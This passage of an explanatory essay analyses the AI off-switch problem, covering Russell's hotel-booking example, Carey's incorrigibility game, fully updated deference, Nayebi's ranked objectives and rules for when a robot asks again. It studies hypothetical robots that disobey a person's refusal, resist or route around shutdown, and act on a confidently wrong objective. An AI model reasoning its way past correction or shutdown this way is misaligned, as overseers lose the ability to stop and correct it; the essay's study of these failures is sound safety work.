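*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives figures for Stuart Russell's example of a robot assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If U, the booking's value to Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once averages 10 and proposing the hotel first averages 18, so the gain from waiting is 8. If the range is −10 to 90, the averages are 40 and 40.5, and the gain is 0.5.

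In the original game, waiting is free. If it instead costs 1 because room prices are rising, the first robot still asks but the second books at once, since neither will pay more for human input than its remaining expected loss. Each robot calculates that loss from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the true range is −40 to 60 but the robot believes it is −10 to 90, Alice's answer is worth 8 but the robot values it at 0.5. The error that makes a system stop asking too early therefore also makes it undervalue correction afterwards.

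Human mistakes weaken the incentive further. Suppose the robot believes that the hotel's value to Alice lies between −10 and 90, and that her answer misrepresents her wishes with probability e. Proposing the hotel and obeying her then averages 40.5 − 41e, which is less than the 40 it would average by booking without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. If e is 2% and Alice says no, there is an 84% chance that she would dislike the hotel. The robot would still book it, because the hotel's average value to her is only −5 if she would dislike it but 45 if she would like it. Neth points out that such a robot still has reason to listen to Alice, but not to obey her.

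In this case, the robot is more willing to ask Alice under minimax regret. Booking without asking could lose 10, and obeying Alice loses at most 90e on average, so the robot obeys as long as e is below 11%. But if it treats any single answer as possibly wrong and assigns no probability to the error, obeying could lose 90, so it books at once. Neth similarly argues that agents that give extra weight to worst cases may refuse even free information, because it might mislead them.

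Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied people who make mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × the average rate at which approval becomes likelier as U rises − |μ| × the probability that the person overrides the robot.

Uncertainty raises the first term, provided the person's decisions track what is good for them. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overrode it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty and a very unreliable passenger, so it should not offer the child an off switch. A robot made as uncertain as possible would be useless at choosing plans, so a designer can't solve the problem that way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people have limited rationality,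 the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes how that uncertainty can stop giving a system a reason to defer. A capable system could avoid being shut down, learn all it can from watching people, and then pursue what it has learned. Once no further evidence would change its beliefs, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a fixed objective. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, noting that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game.

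If the system has learned the right objective by then, losing the incentive does little harm. The danger is that its prior or its model of the person makes it confident in the wrong objective. People most need to intervene in that case, but the system's calculation gives their intervention the least value.

### Correction outside the calculation

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds a game around such an error. One action is worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot believes that the −50 is 54. The risky action looks better to this robot whatever the fact is, so it calculates an expected loss of 0 and no order can change its choice. A shutdown instruction does not help if the robot may weigh it against its own judgement. The faulty robot causes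 a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the maximum gain of 2.

If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, people can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. This averages 0.9, and it relies on one small module working rather than the whole prior and reward function. But if the robot can reach its goal by a path where people can't press the button, it still takes that path. Carey also tries giving the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected. The robot then avoids the button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit.

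*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) groups that compensating reward under "indifference" and describes another approach, in which the system plans as if nobody will ever interrupt it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the system five separate objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and earning a bounded reward for the task. They are weighted so that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that this produces the intended behaviour in a version of the off-switch game, and that no single reward function can do so in every problem of a broad class.

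Under such a ranking, a low estimate of expected loss can no longer make the system dismiss an instruction to stop, but the system will also obey bad instructions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people are imperfect, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. They also study how this advantage changes when the robot's model is wrong, and suggest that robots should sometimes disobey but err towards obedience. The case for a fixed rule is strongest for shutdown instructions, because obeying a mistaken one usually causes a delay, while wrongly refusing one may have irreversible effects.

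### When to ask again

A person can correct only what they notice, so the system also needs its own reasons to reopen questions. Suppose the dinner robot has heard one truthful "A", has used the full tray ever since, and can ask again. The three families respond differently to the same events:

| What happens | Minimax regret, tolerance 1 | Expected loss, a question costs 0.1 | Guaranteed value, level 5 |
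|---|---|---|---|
| Tea towels make method D (wrapping every piece) available | A's max regret rises from 0 to 6.6, so the robot asks | A's expected loss rises from 0 to 0.82, so the robot asks | A is still worth at least 6, so the robot carries on |
| The person's preferences may have changed | If w may have moved by 0.01 a month, the robot asks after five months | If each month brings a 1% chance of a completely new w, the robot asks after a year | If w may have moved by 0.01 a month, the robot switches to B after five months without asking |

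The first two rules can use old answers to judge a new option. To handle changing preferences, both need an assumption about how fast people change, which can't be learned from the answers in advance. If the chance of change is set to zero, neither robot would ever ask again to check whether preferences had changed. The expected-loss figure counts only one evening, so a robot that counted all future evenings would ask much sooner.

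Halpern and Leung describe minimax regret as dynamically inconsistent, meaning that a plan that looks best beforehand may no longer look best when it is time to carry it out. Suppose the robot knows that the person answers "A or B?" wrongly 10% of the time. Before asking, its best plan is to do whatever the person says, which loses at most 1.4 on average for any w. After the robot hears "A", every w is still possible, so if it applies minimax regret afresh, it picks C and abandons the plan. Halpern and Leung add that nearly every rule other than maximising expected value has this problem.

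One remedy is to work backwards and consider only plans that the system will follow. Lim and Park propose another, in which the system chooses in advance which set of beliefs it will use after each possible answer. It then minimises the worst regret under those beliefs, so the plan and the later choice agree. The designer has to supply the beliefs, which loses some of the advantage of minimax regret, that it doesn't need probabilities.

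The guaranteed-value robot avoids most of this calculation. Once it has switched to B, no change in w can push the value below the guaranteed level, so it never asks again, even if another method would now be worth much more to the person.
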